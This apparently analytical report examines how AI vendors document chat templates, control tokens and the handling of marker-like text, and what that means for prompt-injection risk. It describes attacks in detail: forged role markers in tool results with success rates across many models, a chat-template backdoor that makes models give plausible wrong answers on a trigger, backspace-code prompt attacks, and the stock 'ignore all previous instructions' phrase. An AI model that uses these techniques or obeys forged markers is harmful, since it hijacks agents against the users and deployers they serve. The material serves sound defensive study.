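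Meta released its newer open model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026. Its format resembles harmony, with separate messages addressed to the model itself, to a tool or to the user. *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's documentation for a compressed version of the model, explains that an earlier template could leave two conflicting lines about reasoning effort in the prompt, and asks anyone who had already downloaded that version to do so again. This notice documents the template change properly, giving both the symptom and the remedy.

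*Gemma* (2024), Google's first paper on its open models, gives the tokens that open and close a turn, the two role names ("user" and "model") and a sample dialogue. It warns that the model will very likely write worse answers without them. Mistral, a French developer, and the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba have also written about marker text.

| Developer | Template | Control tokens | Advice on marker-like text | Text added to the input | Changes |
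|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (gpt-oss) | Guide and open-source code | In the open-source tokenizer | Its library rejects such text by default | Reasoning level, in the system message | Names the tokenizer it extended |
| Meta (Llama 4, Muse Glimmer) | Worked examples; template file | Full list for Llama 4; 2,048 reserved entries in Muse Glimmer | None for Llama 4 | Start-of-text token; line on reasoning strength | Notice of a corrected template |
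| Mistral | One for each tokenizer version | Explained in a guide | Warns, and explains how to encode messages separately | Start-of-text token | Differences between versions |
| Qwen | Includes tool calls and reasoning | Three main ones in a table, others in examples | Warning and instructions in an early note, none in the Qwen3 guide | No default system message since Qwen3 | Explained why it changed its handling rule |
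| Google (first Gemma) | Sample dialogue | Turn tokens and role names | None in its account of the format | Turn and role markers | First release |

DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, also publish their tokenizer configurations, which let Zhan and colleagues include both in their count of unprotected markers.

Publishing a model's input format does not show that the model resists prompt injection. Meta reports that attacks on Muse Glimmer succeeded 28.4% of the time on a version of the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 25.6% for Google's Gemma4-31B and 40.3% for Qwen3.6-27B. A deployer choosing between these models would learn more about its risk from these rates than from the models' templates.

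### Mistral's separate encoding

Mistral's first tokenizer put a bracketed tag before and after each user message and tokenized the tags as ordinary text. Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* warns that a user of a chat application could type the tags into a message and that "nothing stops him". From the second version on, the tags are control tokens that exist only as ids. Software encodes the message separately and places the ids for the opening and closing tags around it. Mistral still writes out the tags in its documentation, but only for human readers.

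The company's open-source library, mistral-common, works this way. In an example from Mistral AI's *Tokenizers*, the message "Hello, how are you?" becomes

1, 3, 22177, 1044, 2606, 1584, 1636, 1063, 4

where 1 starts the conversation, 3 and 4 open and close the user's message, and the six ids between them are the text. The library works from the list of messages and never has to search a finished string for tags, so it has no occasion to mistake a forged tag for a real one. This is essentially the remedy that Karpathy asked for.

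This protection only covers people whose software works the same way. A programmer who copies the written template and fills it in as text produces one long string again and loses the protection. Mistral AI's *Demystifying Mistral's Instruct Tokenization & Chat Templates* names mistral-common and the model repositories on Hugging Face as the authorities on the company's formats.

### How Qwen gave up its safe default

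The Qwen team considered forged turns early on, when choosing its chat format. According to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), the team rejected plain labels such as "human" and "assistant" because a model might struggle to tell a label from the same word in ordinary text. It chose OpenAI's ChatML format, whose markers are special tokens that never appear in pretraining.

The first Qwen models then used three of the four handling rules in quick succession. At first the tokenizer encoded marker text as ordinary text. An update by the developer yangapku, *update cpu support, readme and convert_tokens_to_string*, made it reject marker text, with a note to users that the tokenizer "rejects attacks" and would throw an error. A later update, Qwen's *refactor tokenization and update readme*, made it convert marker text into control tokens and added a comment that injection prevention was now off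 by default.

Qwen's *Tokenization* explains why the team changed the default. In its example, a line of code prints the end-of-document marker, and the new default turns that marker into the real control token. The team called the old default, which encodes the marker as ordinary text, "the correct one". It switched because other developers' software expected the marker to become a control token, a practice the team described as unsafe, and because the old default made extra work for those developers. The note also gives the setting that turns the protection back on.

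The new default mainly affected people who assembled the input themselves, because Qwen's own function for assembling a chat still encoded message content as ordinary text. The team also gave its spare control tokens more unusual spellings to make accidental matches less likely.

This account of a handling rule is unusually frank, and it suggests why unsafe defaults have lasted. A developer that adopts a safe default alone breaks compatibility with everyone else's tools and gets the complaints. Qwen at least told deployers what the tokenizer did and how to change it.

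Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the guide for Qwen3, omits the warning. It gives a vocabulary of 151,646 tokens, of which 151,643 are ordinary, leaving only the three control tokens in its table. The markers for tool calls and reasoning, which the splitting option tends to miss, appear in the guide's examples but not in the table. A deployer that filtered only the tokens in the table would leave those markers unfiltered.

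### What the hosts leave open

Readers who know which software a host runs may still not know its handling rule, because the rule could vary by model and version. Zhan and colleagues found that vLLM lets forged markers through in tool results. But an older version of vLLM's code has a separate path for Mistral's tokenizers, which accepts input that the template step has already turned into ids and is compatible with Mistral's separate encoding.

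Hosts mostly describe how to get Muse Glimmer working. Together AI, a large host, tells customers that the model supports tool calling through its chat template. The template identifies the rules for arranging messages, but customers would also need to know how the host tokenizes a tool result that contains a marker. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) explains how to rent a server for the model. The customer chooses a cloud provider, a region, a type of chip, and settings for authentication and scaling, then sends messages to an API in the usual format of roles and content. None of those choices determines how the server encodes marker text.

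Engineers document special tokens carefully when a mistake would break the product. vLLM's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a set of instructions for serving the model, explains that two vLLM components read the markers in the model's output to separate reasoning, tool calls and answers. If the server strips the special tokens too early, the reasoning ends up in the same field as the answer. An operator would notice that within minutes, but would see no sign that a server accepts forged markers until somebody sends one.

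Special tokens in user text can crash a host's inference servers if mishandled, according to a talk at Black Hat (2025), a security conference. The speaker stressed that hundreds of customers can share one such server, which gives hosts their own reason to handle marker text properly.

OpenAI's guide to verifying gpt-oss implementations explains how outsiders can check a host by testing its tool calling and comparing its benchmark results with OpenAI's own. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, OpenAI reports 80.1% for gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning level without tools. If a host's copy scores far lower, a badly applied template is one possible cause. But the science questions don't contain forged markers, so a host could match OpenAI's score and still turn untrusted text into a system message.

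A published tokenizer lets a customer check a host's marker handling more directly if the host reports how many tokens it processed. The customer could send the same message with and without a marker, compare the counts, and use the tokenizer to interpret the difference. With Phi-3's assistant marker, the difference should be one token if the host converts the marker, about six if it encodes the marker as ordinary text, and none if it removes the marker. A host that rejects such text would return an error. The customer would have to repeat the test for tool results and for each tool-protocol marker, but it would still take little effort. The result is reliable only if the reported count matches what the model received.

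### Reading a template

Publishing these details is useful for more than injection testing. For the role-swapping experiment in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, the researchers ran the open models with their native templates in Ollama, a program for running models locally. They recorded the exact tags, so others can check the experiment down to the characters at the boundary of each message.

A template can also show a deployer that roles are less separate in the token stream than the API's list of roles suggests. Qwen3's template places tool results, such as an email the deployer submits under the tool role, inside a user turn with an extra pair of tags around them. Mistral AI says that with its first tokenizer, its library puts the system prompt at the start of the first user message by default.

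Most templates are small programs written in Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* describes how Qwen-3's template searches backwards through the conversation for the last real user message and uses its position to decide how much of the model's earlier reasoning to keep. A programmer whose agent is missing its earlier reasoning can therefore check whether the template removed it.

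Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, showed that an attacker can use the same conditions to plant a backdoor. Their attacker downloads an open model, adds fewer than ten lines to its template and uploads the result for others to use. The weights stay the same. If T is the original template and m the conversation, the altered template is

T′(m) = p ⊕ T(m) if the latest user message contains the trigger phrase, and T′(m) = T(m) otherwise

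where p is a hidden instruction that goes in as system text, ahead of anything the deployer wrote. Until somebody uses the trigger phrase, the model receives exactly the same input as it would from the genuine template.

The researchers tested 18 models from seven families on 500 factual questions in each of four conditions, with the clean or the altered template and with or without the trigger. The trigger was a natural request for precision, and the hidden instruction was to give plausible wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the altered template was used with the trigger, but stayed within about two points of the baseline in the other conditions. The errors were easy to miss. For example, one model's answer was that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest.

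A second hidden instruction got models to include the attacker's web address in 90% of answers when the address was visible, and in 81% when it was in a hidden comment. On three models, attack success varied by less than 5% on average across four serving programs, including Ollama and vLLM.

The team then ran 3,868 agent tasks on two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, the triggered backdoor achieved the attacker's goal 69% of the time with gpt-oss-20b, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B, compared with under 1% without the trigger. Qwen3-8B often ran out of tokens or reasoned only about the user's task, so its lower rate doesn't show that it recognised the attack. A defence that puts delimiters around untrusted content had no measurable effect because the hidden instruction was in the system message, not the content. On the other benchmark, a defensive instruction reduced the attack's success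 rate on Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

An attacker could realistically get an altered model to victims, because developers usually release full-precision weights and volunteers make most of the compressed versions that people run. As of April 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million files in GGUF, the most popular compressed format, which bundles the template and the weights in one file. Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered models there, and the site's security scans raised no warning. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, but neither company had committed to a fix when the researchers wrote their paper.

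A deployer can defend itself by extracting the template from the file and comparing it line by line with the developer's official version, which would reveal any added condition. Fogel and colleagues consider this impractical at scale, because many organisations alter templates for legitimate reasons and the comparison would flag those changes too. They also propose automatic scans for suspicious patterns, though a careful attacker could disguise the code. A platform may be able to review every template, since the 1.8 million files contain only 3,130 distinct ones.

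Meta has made the comparison easy for Muse Glimmer by publishing its own compressed files and stating that the template inside them is byte-for-byte identical to the 9,992-character file in the main repository. Meta has already corrected that template once, so an unaltered copy of the older version would also fail the comparison. Users therefore need the earlier official versions too.

The backdoor works because people download and run templates that strangers may have edited. A closed vendor that published its template as documentation would not create this risk, since readers could not alter the copy on its servers, but they could not inspect that copy either. Similarly, a customer who rents an open model can read the official template but cannot compare it with the one the host is running.

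## What vendors of closed APIs document

OpenAI's closed API also started out with a published format. On March 1, 2023, OpenAI opened the model behind ChatGPT to other companies' software. The launch post, *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, explained that chat models take a sequence of messages instead of plain text. It added, "for the curious", that the API still turned the messages into one stream of tokens, and it linked to a description of the raw format, Chat Markup Language (ChatML).

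In that description, OpenAI wrote a whole conversation in two ways. The first was a list in which each control token was a separate object labelled "token" and everything else was an ordinary string. Nothing in a string could become a control token, whatever it spelled. The second was a single string with the markers typed into it, which OpenAI called the "unsafe raw string" format. OpenAI warned that user input could inject markers into this string, much as in SQL injection. Karpathy made the same comparison and asked for the same remedy 17 months later.

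OpenAI also disclosed that it had trained its models on only a few system messages, so examples from the user influenced them much more. It suggested moving instructions into a user message if the system message failed. This was useful to anyone who had planned to rely on the system message for security. OpenAI hoped that markers would help to "mitigate and eventually solve injections", since they would indicate to the model who had written each piece of text. Three years of experiments have not shown that markers can solve injections.

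### Microsoft's advice to Azure customers

OpenAI said that developers could expect to write ChatML directly at some point. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, already let customers do so with one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)* describes how customers typed the markers into one long string, the form that OpenAI had called unsafe, and sent it to the model. The server must have converted the markers into control tokens, because the model would otherwise have received no turns. Customers could therefore infer that the server would convert forged markers in the string as well as genuine ones.

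Microsoft recommended that its customers prevent end users from including special tokens in their input and check that each prompt was well formed. It named the markers that start and end a message, gave their ids (100264 and 100265), and provided sample code for counting tokens. A deployer could use this information to write a short filter and test it quickly.

But the advice covered only input from end users. Elsewhere in the guide, Microsoft suggested looking up relevant reference material when a question comes in and placing it in the system message. The advice would not have covered a marker hidden in that material, which would have entered the most privileged message in the prompt. Microsoft's sample code for building a prompt also pasted each message's text between the markers without removing anything, so a programmer who copied the code and skipped the advice had no protection.

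Microsoft kept the advice in place as the model approached its retirement from standard deployment in February 2025. In July 2025 the guide was still online, but it directed readers to the Chat Completion API, the only way to use the GPT-4 models. According to Microsoft's *Prompt engineering techniques*, customers of that API supply the conversation as an "array of dictionaries", or a list of messages with labelled fields, and the service places the markers. This is much safer than asking every customer to assemble the string. But the old advice concerned prompts that customers wrote out in full, so customers of the newer API cannot tell from it whether marker text inside a message still needs filtering.

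### How OpenAI withdrew ChatML

OpenAI's description of ChatML did not last as long. The developer edwardzjl (2023) saved a copy, *openai's chat markup language*, on December 1, 2023. By then the page opened with a notice that OpenAI was not maintaining it and that it offered only general insight into the format.

On OpenAI's developer forum, a user called hanchung.lee pointed out that the file had gone from the company's Python repository after version 1.0 and asked when to expect an update. Someone replied, without giving a reason, that OpenAI should not be expected to publish it again, though that might change. The reply apparently came from Logan Kilpatrick, who co-wrote the launch post, since hanchung.lee thanked him for it. Hanchung.lee called the news unfortunate and thought a public version would benefit "the whole ecosystem".

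Another, angrier participant in the thread wrote that OpenAI had not released the new format and tokens that its models had used since the "0613" versions, so the public description had been out of date for some time. They also reported that a change to an older model had broken developers' applications for a week, and guessed from its odd output that OpenAI had given it a format it was not trained on. The guess may well be wrong, since a model can produce odd output for many reasons, but a line in a changelog would have let them check.

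ChatML itself outlived its documentation at OpenAI, since the Qwen team had adopted it.

### What deployers send now

The visible part of OpenAI's API has barely changed since 2023. The example in the launch post was a list of one message with two fields, a role ("user") and content (a question). An example for GPT-5.6 in a recent OpenAI safety guide has the same two fields. This stability benefits deployers because OpenAI can change the underlying format without breaking their code, but it also means they have no reason to notice when the format changes.

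OpenAI's documents define the system role in different ways. Its API reference describes a system message as instructions provided by the developer, i.e. the deployer. In its Model Spec, system messages come from OpenAI, and the deployer's instructions have the developer role, one rank below. The first draft of the Spec, OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* of May 2024, notes that the developer role was "formerly 'system'". A deployer that still sends "system" messages is therefore probably getting developer rank, but it has to combine two documents to work this out.

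In the same draft, OpenAI briefly showed how a message from the assistant to a programming tool "might appear" as tokens, with markers around the role, the recipient and the content. Some of this arrangement reappeared in harmony in 2025. OpenAI then said the document would deal with whole messages and leave the token format aside. A later version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) defines tokens, for the document's purposes, only as a unit for measuring the length of inputs and outputs.

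### Untrusted text in the Model Spec

OpenAI has written much more about how its models should treat third-party text once that text is labeled. The lowest tier in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, "No Authority", covers tool messages, the assistant's own earlier messages, and quoted or untrusted text in other messages. The model should ignore instructions from this tier unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to them.

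Delegation has limits. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to follow the security procedures on a company wiki page, where an attacker has added a step to turn off two-factor authentication. The assistant should point out the suspicious steps and ask before carrying out any of them.

Under the Spec, instructions in *unquoted* plain text in a user message count as the user's own. If the email assistant pastes a stranger's email straight into a user message, any instructions in that email carry the user's authority under OpenAI's policy. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues advised deployers to put third-party text in a separate user message. To meet the Spec's standard, deployers would also have to quote the text or mark it as untrusted.

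In the 2024 draft, OpenAI "strongly" advised developers to put untrusted data in YAML, JSON or XML, three common formats for structured data. It noted that JSON and XML require escaping, while YAML relies on indentation. It also warned that without such formatting, the model could have extreme difficulty distinguishing an injected instruction from the developer's. OpenAI could give this practical advice without revealing any control tokens.

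By 2025 the Spec listed untrusted text as a type of content, alongside ordinary text and images. This sounds close to the separate input for data that Willison had wished for in 2022. But in *Regarding the “untrusted_text blocks” Described in the Model Spec*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether to use it by wrapping the text in a code block labelled "untrusted_text". The developer had tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it seemed to work. Someone replied that the model was older than the feature, and that GPT-4.1 had seemed less likely to obey injected instructions inside such blocks. Neither cited a documented format. OpenAI cautions that some definitions in the Spec describe options still under development, and refers readers to the API reference for what is currently available.

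If the label is only ordinary text, a stranger can imitate it and close the block early. The developer in the thread seems to have thought of this, since the code escapes the text first. A control token that only the API could insert would be safer.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America, the revision added a subsection on how earlier conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) used a line-by-line comparison of the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. He could do this because OpenAI publishes the Spec in dated versions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also has a section on what is new and what it retired. With ChatML, by contrast, users had to infer changes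 from the models' behaviour.

OpenAI's public explanations of prompt injection concentrate on training and monitoring. The company trains its models to rank instructions and runs automated systems that scan for attacks and block them. It has observed that attackers adapted to smarter models by adding social engineering. Its example is an email that reads like a colleague's follow-up to last week's meeting and lists "action items" that involve looking up an employee's name and address. The email doesn't imitate any markers, which is a good reason for OpenAI to put most of its effort into other defences.

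### Text that OpenAI adds

The Spec discloses that OpenAI may insert system messages into API requests, and that developers may not know these messages exist or what they contain. Vendor documentation rarely includes such a disclosure, and a deployer that reads it at least knows to look for inserted messages.

Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, sent GPT-5 only the words "current date" through the API, and it returned the right date, August 15, 2025. A model can't learn today's date from its training data, so something else must have supplied it. When he added his own system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the same date in French, so his prompt had not replaced the hidden one.

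The forum thread *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* describes how a developer ran into the same problem in February 2026 while writing tests for a scheduling agent. The tests used search results from a particular day, so the agent had to treat that day as the current date. The developer told four models to behave as though the date were February 6. GPT-5.2 did so. GPT-5 mini answered February 12 and reported high confidence, explaining that it was following the system message. The instruction hierarchy appears to have worked as designed, giving OpenAI's text priority over the developer's, but the developer could not see OpenAI's text.

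Another user in the same thread posted what they took to be the hidden message. According to that user, the message contained instructions to be concise, to "engage warmly" and to avoid emojis unless asked, and it allowed users or developers to override these defaults.

None of this text seems dangerous, but a deployer's injection tests measure its own prompt together with whatever OpenAI has added. If OpenAI edits the hidden message, the results can change even if the deployer has changed nothing.

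OpenAI makes a firmer promise to users of ChatGPT and its other consumer products. It commits to further transparency when it adapts a model's behaviour in significant ways, for example through system messages. It encourages API customers to follow the same principles in their own products, but gives businesses that build on the API only the general warning.

### Text that disappears

The best public evidence that OpenAI has a rule for handling its markers in user input comes from users' reports of unexpected behavior. In *Special characters causing text loss issues*, another thread on the developer forum, a user asked GPT-4 in ChatGPT to repeat the word "blocked", written between the brackets and bars that OpenAI's markers use. The model replied that the user hadn't provided any text. The same happened with other words, unless they included spaces or punctuation. When the user refreshed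 the page, the bracketed word had also disappeared from their own message.

If the tokenizer had removed the word, the saved message should still have contained it, but the word was missing there too. The user had also run the text through OpenAI's public tokenizer library and found nothing wrong. So the software around the model probably deleted the text before tokenization, which fits Karpathy's guess in August 2024 that the service was deleting such strings.

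A user on the forum said OpenAI wanted to stop users' text from turning into control tokens or causing an error. The same user said ChatGPT used a larger set of markers than ChatML, with spellings that OpenAI had not made public. Deleting all text that fits a certain pattern covers secret markers without revealing which ones exist, but it also removes harmless text without notifying the person who wrote it. The thread doesn't show whether the API deletes text in the same way.

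### The answers compared

The table puts the five kinds of disclosure to the vendors. Dates refer to the document, or to the copy of it.

| Vendor and document | Date | Template | Control tokens | Handling of marker-like text | Text added to the input | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, description of ChatML | March 2023 | Published, later withdrawn | Start and end markers | Warns that raw strings allow injection | Not checked | Later marked as unmaintained |
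| OpenAI, Model Spec | October 2025 | Describes messages, not their token format | Treats tokens as a unit of length | Not checked; quoted and untrusted text has no authority | OpenAI may insert system messages that developers don't know about | Dated versions |
| Microsoft Azure, guide to ChatML | July 2025 | Published | Spelling and ids of the start and end markers | Tells deployers to keep them out of users' input | Not checked | Notice that the model had retired |
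| Microsoft Azure, current API | – | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Anthropic, Google, xAI | – | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

The filled rows, including Microsoft's, all concern OpenAI's models, which Microsoft was reselling. They are a poor basis for generalising about Anthropic, Google or xAI, which train their own models and may document more or less. They do show that OpenAI published its template and a security warning when its API was new, and that it now publishes far more about the authority of messages than about how they are encoded.

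### Dropbox and the backspaces

In 2023, security engineers at the file-storage company Dropbox found that undocumented input handling can undermine a deployer's safeguards. They were testing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for products that answer questions about documents. Their prompt told the model to answer only from the supplied text, to say it didn't know if the answer wasn't there, and to follow no further instructions. *Don't you (forget NLP)* (Breitenbach, Wood and colleagues, 2023) reports that control characters could defeat all of these instructions. Control characters are characters such as the backspace and the carriage return, which once moved the cursor on a terminal, and they are unrelated to control tokens.

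GPT-3.5 answered both questions in a prompt when one carriage return separated them, but only the second when 350 did. Inserting 4,000 actual backspace characters did not make it skip the first question, but inserting 450 copies of `\b`, the two-character code programmers type for a backspace, did.

The engineers then put increasing numbers of these codes before questions in their real prompt. One question asked for the title of a 1982 film that the supplied text didn't mention. The model correctly declined to answer after about 330 codes, but named the film (*Tron*) after about 590. With about 3,800 codes, it answered a request for the first 100 words of its prompt with the first 100 digits of pi. GPT-4 with a short context window resisted the technique, but the technique worked on the version with a longer window when the engineers used more than 10,000 codes.

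Breitenbach and colleagues found no detailed discussion of the effect in OpenAI's model documentation and no mention of it in the API reference. They argued that secure prompts depend on a complete understanding of how a model interprets its input. They had reported the behaviour to OpenAI and were still waiting for guidance when they published. In the meantime, they recommended sanitizing input to suit the model, but noted that products that read source code may need those characters.

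The case is weaker evidence for publishing templates than it first appears. OpenAI's tokenizer was already public, and the engineers knew that each code took up one token. In August 2023 they added a link to further research on repeated character sequences, which suggests that the repetition caused much of the problem and that OpenAI had no secret rule for backspaces. OpenAI may not have known about the behaviour until Dropbox reported it, but it could have documented it then. A published handling rule would also have narrowed the search by letting the engineers rule out the API's preprocessing and look at the model itself.

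OpenAI has replaced these models several times, so a deployer can learn nothing about current products from the thresholds. But when strange input to a closed API produces a strange answer, the cause could still be the API, the hidden text, the template or the model, and the deployer controls none of them.

### The reasons OpenAI has given

OpenAI has said little about why it stopped describing its format. In 2023 it told developers that they could use the higher-level API and would not need to deal with ChatML. Developers can write software without knowing the format, but someone assessing an attack may need to know it. In 2024 OpenAI left the token format out of the Spec because the Spec dealt with behaviour at the level of messages. That is a sensible limit for the Spec, but it doesn't settle whether another document should cover the format. The forum reply about the deleted file gave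 no reason.

OpenAI did not argue in any of these places that publishing the format would help attackers. When it first described the format, it put the markers and the injection warning on the same page.

The Spec does explain why OpenAI hides the reasoning that some models write before they answer. OpenAI withholds it because it may contain "unaligned content", such as thoughts about answers that would break the rules, and for competitive reasons. A chat template contains no reasoning, so only the competitive concern could apply to it, and only if the template revealed how OpenAI structures its tools or its training data. But OpenAI has since published harmony, including its roles, channels and tool calls, so any commercial value left in the format of its closed models would have to come from how that format differs from harmony.

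## Whether deployers can judge injection risk without this information

A deployer that wants vendors of closed APIs to publish their formats could argue as follows:

1. To judge its risk of prompt injection, a deployer must test its product against the strongest attacks it is likely to face.
2. Some of these attacks depend on the model's template or on the service's handling rule.
3. Vendors of closed APIs withhold both.
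4. So businesses that build on closed APIs cannot judge their risk.

OpenAI no longer describes the token format of its closed models, so at least one large vendor withholds this information. But a tester may not need the vendor's cooperation, because they can guess the template or borrow one from a similar model.

An exception to the claim about testing is a deployer who assumes that some injections will succeed and limits the damage they could do. If the email assistant can read messages but can't send, forward or delete them, a stranger who hijacks it can do little more than make it produce a misleading summary, so the deployer hardly needs to know how often that would happen. But most companies want agents that can act. To decide which actions an agent can take without asking the user, they need at least a rough idea of how often injections succeed.

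### How much the right template matters

Some strong attacks, such as the forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues used, don't involve markers. For attacks that do, *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the template. The basic attack hid a line in a tool result telling the model to ignore all previous instructions, followed by the attacker's instruction. In the plain version, both were ordinary text. In the other, forged system markers surrounded the first line and forged user markers surrounded the instruction.

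Across six open models, forging the model's own markers raised the average attack success rate from 15% to 46% on 1,054 cases from InjecAgent and from 5% to 32% on 389 cases from AgentDojo.

They then tried each model's format, and that of Google's Gemma 3, on all the other models and on three closed ones. A deployer that has to test a closed model with borrowed templates is in a similar position. The attack success rates on InjecAgent (in %) were as follows.

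| Model under attack | Plain text | Its own template | Best borrowed template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0 | 57.2 | 0.3 (gpt-oss) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.2 | 14.1 | 0.5 (Gemma 3) |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.6 | 39.4 | 35.8 (Kimi K2) |
| Kimi K2 | 15.6 | 67.3 | 53.7 (Qwen3) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.1 | 79.3 | 40.5 (Gemma 3) |
| Grok-2 | 16.4 | 16.6 | 12.8 (Qwen3) |
| GPT-4o | 9.6 | not public | 31.7 (Qwen3) |
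| Grok-3 | 2.3 | not public | 50.9 (Gemma 3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.4 | not public | 27.4 (Qwen3) |

The GLM-4.5 results are the strongest argument for disclosure. Anyone with the model's template could hijack it in most cases. A tester without the template could have run the plain attack and all six borrowed formats, more than 7,000 trials in total, seen about eight successes, and reasonably concluded that the model was almost immune.

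Kimi K2 is the counterexample, because Qwen's format worked on it 53.7% of the time. A tester who had never seen Kimi's template would still have found a serious problem. The two formats share an end-of-message marker, which probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation because Llama 4's format has none of Kimi's markers and still succeeded 40.4% of the time.

On Llama 4, injections in formats borrowed from other models all succeeded less often than plain-text injections, but plain text already worked half the time, so a deployer could have seen the risk without knowing the template. Grok-2's own format gave attackers almost no advantage on InjecAgent. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is because the format uses little more than a separator and labels such as "Human:", which carry less authority than distinctive markers.

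So the template's value to a tester varies enormously, and it is greatest for a model that otherwise looks safe. A deployer can't tell from the outside whether its vendor's model is more like GLM-4.5 or Kimi K2, because low injection success rates with borrowed formats could mean either that the model is robust or that the formats were wrong.

Chang and colleagues reduced the guesswork by putting the markers from all the candidate formats into a single attack. On AgentDojo, this mixture beat the plain attack on all three models they tried, and its results varied much less than those of a format picked at random. But the mixture always included the target's own template, so the experiment doesn't show that a mixture works when the real template is missing, which could easily happen with a closed model.

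A tester may not need to get the template exactly right, either. Attacks with forged markers still succeeded more often than plain-text attacks after the researchers randomly edited 10% of the characters in the markers. But replacing the letters with look-alikes from other alphabets cut the success rate on Qwen3 from 54.8% to 17.5%, the same as for plain text.

### Whether the markers became control tokens

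Chang and colleagues reached all nine models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies' servers, rather than running the open models themselves. Together AI hosted Qwen3, gpt-oss and Llama 4, Z.AI hosted its own GLM-4.5, and Moonshot hosted its own Kimi K2. The researchers sent text and got text back, so they could not observe whether a host had turned the forged markers into control tokens.

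This makes the GLM-4.5 result harder to interpret. If Z.AI's server converted the markers into control tokens, the attack needed both the right spelling and an unsafe handling rule, and Z.AI could have removed much of the risk by changing a setting. If the server encoded them as ordinary text, the model was responding to the spelling, and only further training or another safeguard would help.

The tests that Zhan and colleagues ran with raw token ids point towards conversion. Averaged over InjecAgent's two attack types, forged markers hijacked GLM-4.5 about 82% of the time as control tokens and about 19% as ordinary text. The 57.2% in the table is closer to the higher figure, but this is only a hint because the two teams wrote different attacks. Zhan and colleagues also note that one of their GLM-4.5 rates, 71.5%, matches a rate in *ChatInject*. The match is probably a coincidence, because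 the *ChatInject* rate comes from a different attack that uses a fake seven-turn conversation, and it covers both attack types instead of one.

A deployer with the template could have run the attack that worked. Even without the template, a deployer would have known not to trust a test that left out the real markers if Z.AI had disclosed that its server converts marker text.

### What borrowed templates revealed about closed models

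GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have since been replaced, and attack success rates on them reveal little about their successors, but they do show how a test with borrowed templates can turn out. On all three models, at least one borrowed format raised the success rate on InjecAgent by more than 20 points over plain text. The choice of format mattered a great deal. On Grok-3, Gemma 3's format worked 50.9% of the time and GLM-4.5's only 2.4%, so a tester who tried only GLM-4.5's would have badly underestimated the risk.

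A sensible guess is the format of an open model from the same company. On AgentDojo, this was the best choice for GPT-4o (using gpt-oss's format, 40.1%), Grok-3 (Grok-2's, 37.0%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (Gemma 3's, 10.3%). On InjecAgent, it wasn't the best choice for any of them.

Chang and colleagues infer from these results that many closed models use templates similar to those of popular open ones. That is plausible, but the models might instead respond to anything that looks like a chat format. In either case, an attacker with the true template could succeed at least this often, and nobody outside the three companies could tell how much more often.

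### Forged conversations in newer models

In October 2026, Edelman and colleagues reported much higher success against newer closed models, again without any template from the vendors. Their attack, which they call role spoofing, placed a short fake conversation inside a tool result. In it, the model had already finished the user's task and the user had asked for something else. The fake conversation imitated both the markers that structure a real one and the way people write in one.

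They wanted to know whether models mistake a forged user for the real one, which is a slightly different question from whether an attack succeeds. A model might refuse the attacker's task simply because it would refuse anybody who asked. So for over one hundred pairs of tasks per model, drawn from the part of AgentDojo that simulates office work, they also ran a control in which the real user made the attacker's request. They then calculated

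R = (success rate when a forged user asks) / (success rate when the real user asks)

A ratio of 100% means that the model obeys the forged user as readily as the real one.

| Model | Forged user asks (%) | Real user asks (%) | Ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7 | 66.6 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8 | 49.8 | 96.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2 | 46.9 | 96.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2 | 65.5 | 65.9 |
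| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7 | 28.6 | 103.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0 | 34.8 | 63.1 |

The researchers attribute Claude Opus 5's ratio of over 100% to chance. The ratio is a good measure of confusion about roles, but a deployer should look at how often the attack succeeds when the request is forged as a user message. Claude Sonnet 5 carried out the attacker's task more often than Claude Opus 5 (43.2% against 29.7%), but its ratio was much lower because it was also much more willing to carry out such tasks for a real user. A company that chose the model with the lower ratio would therefore get the one that was hijacked more often.

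In a second, simpler test, the researchers removed the difference between the user's tasks and the attacker's. They had Claude Opus 5 write 24 tasks in five settings, such as email and bank accounts, and drew both the user's task and the attacker's from that pool. In about a third of the possible combinations, the attacker's task was security-sensitive, like wiring an invoice payment to an outside account. The attack succeeded every time on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, more than 98% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 72.5% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

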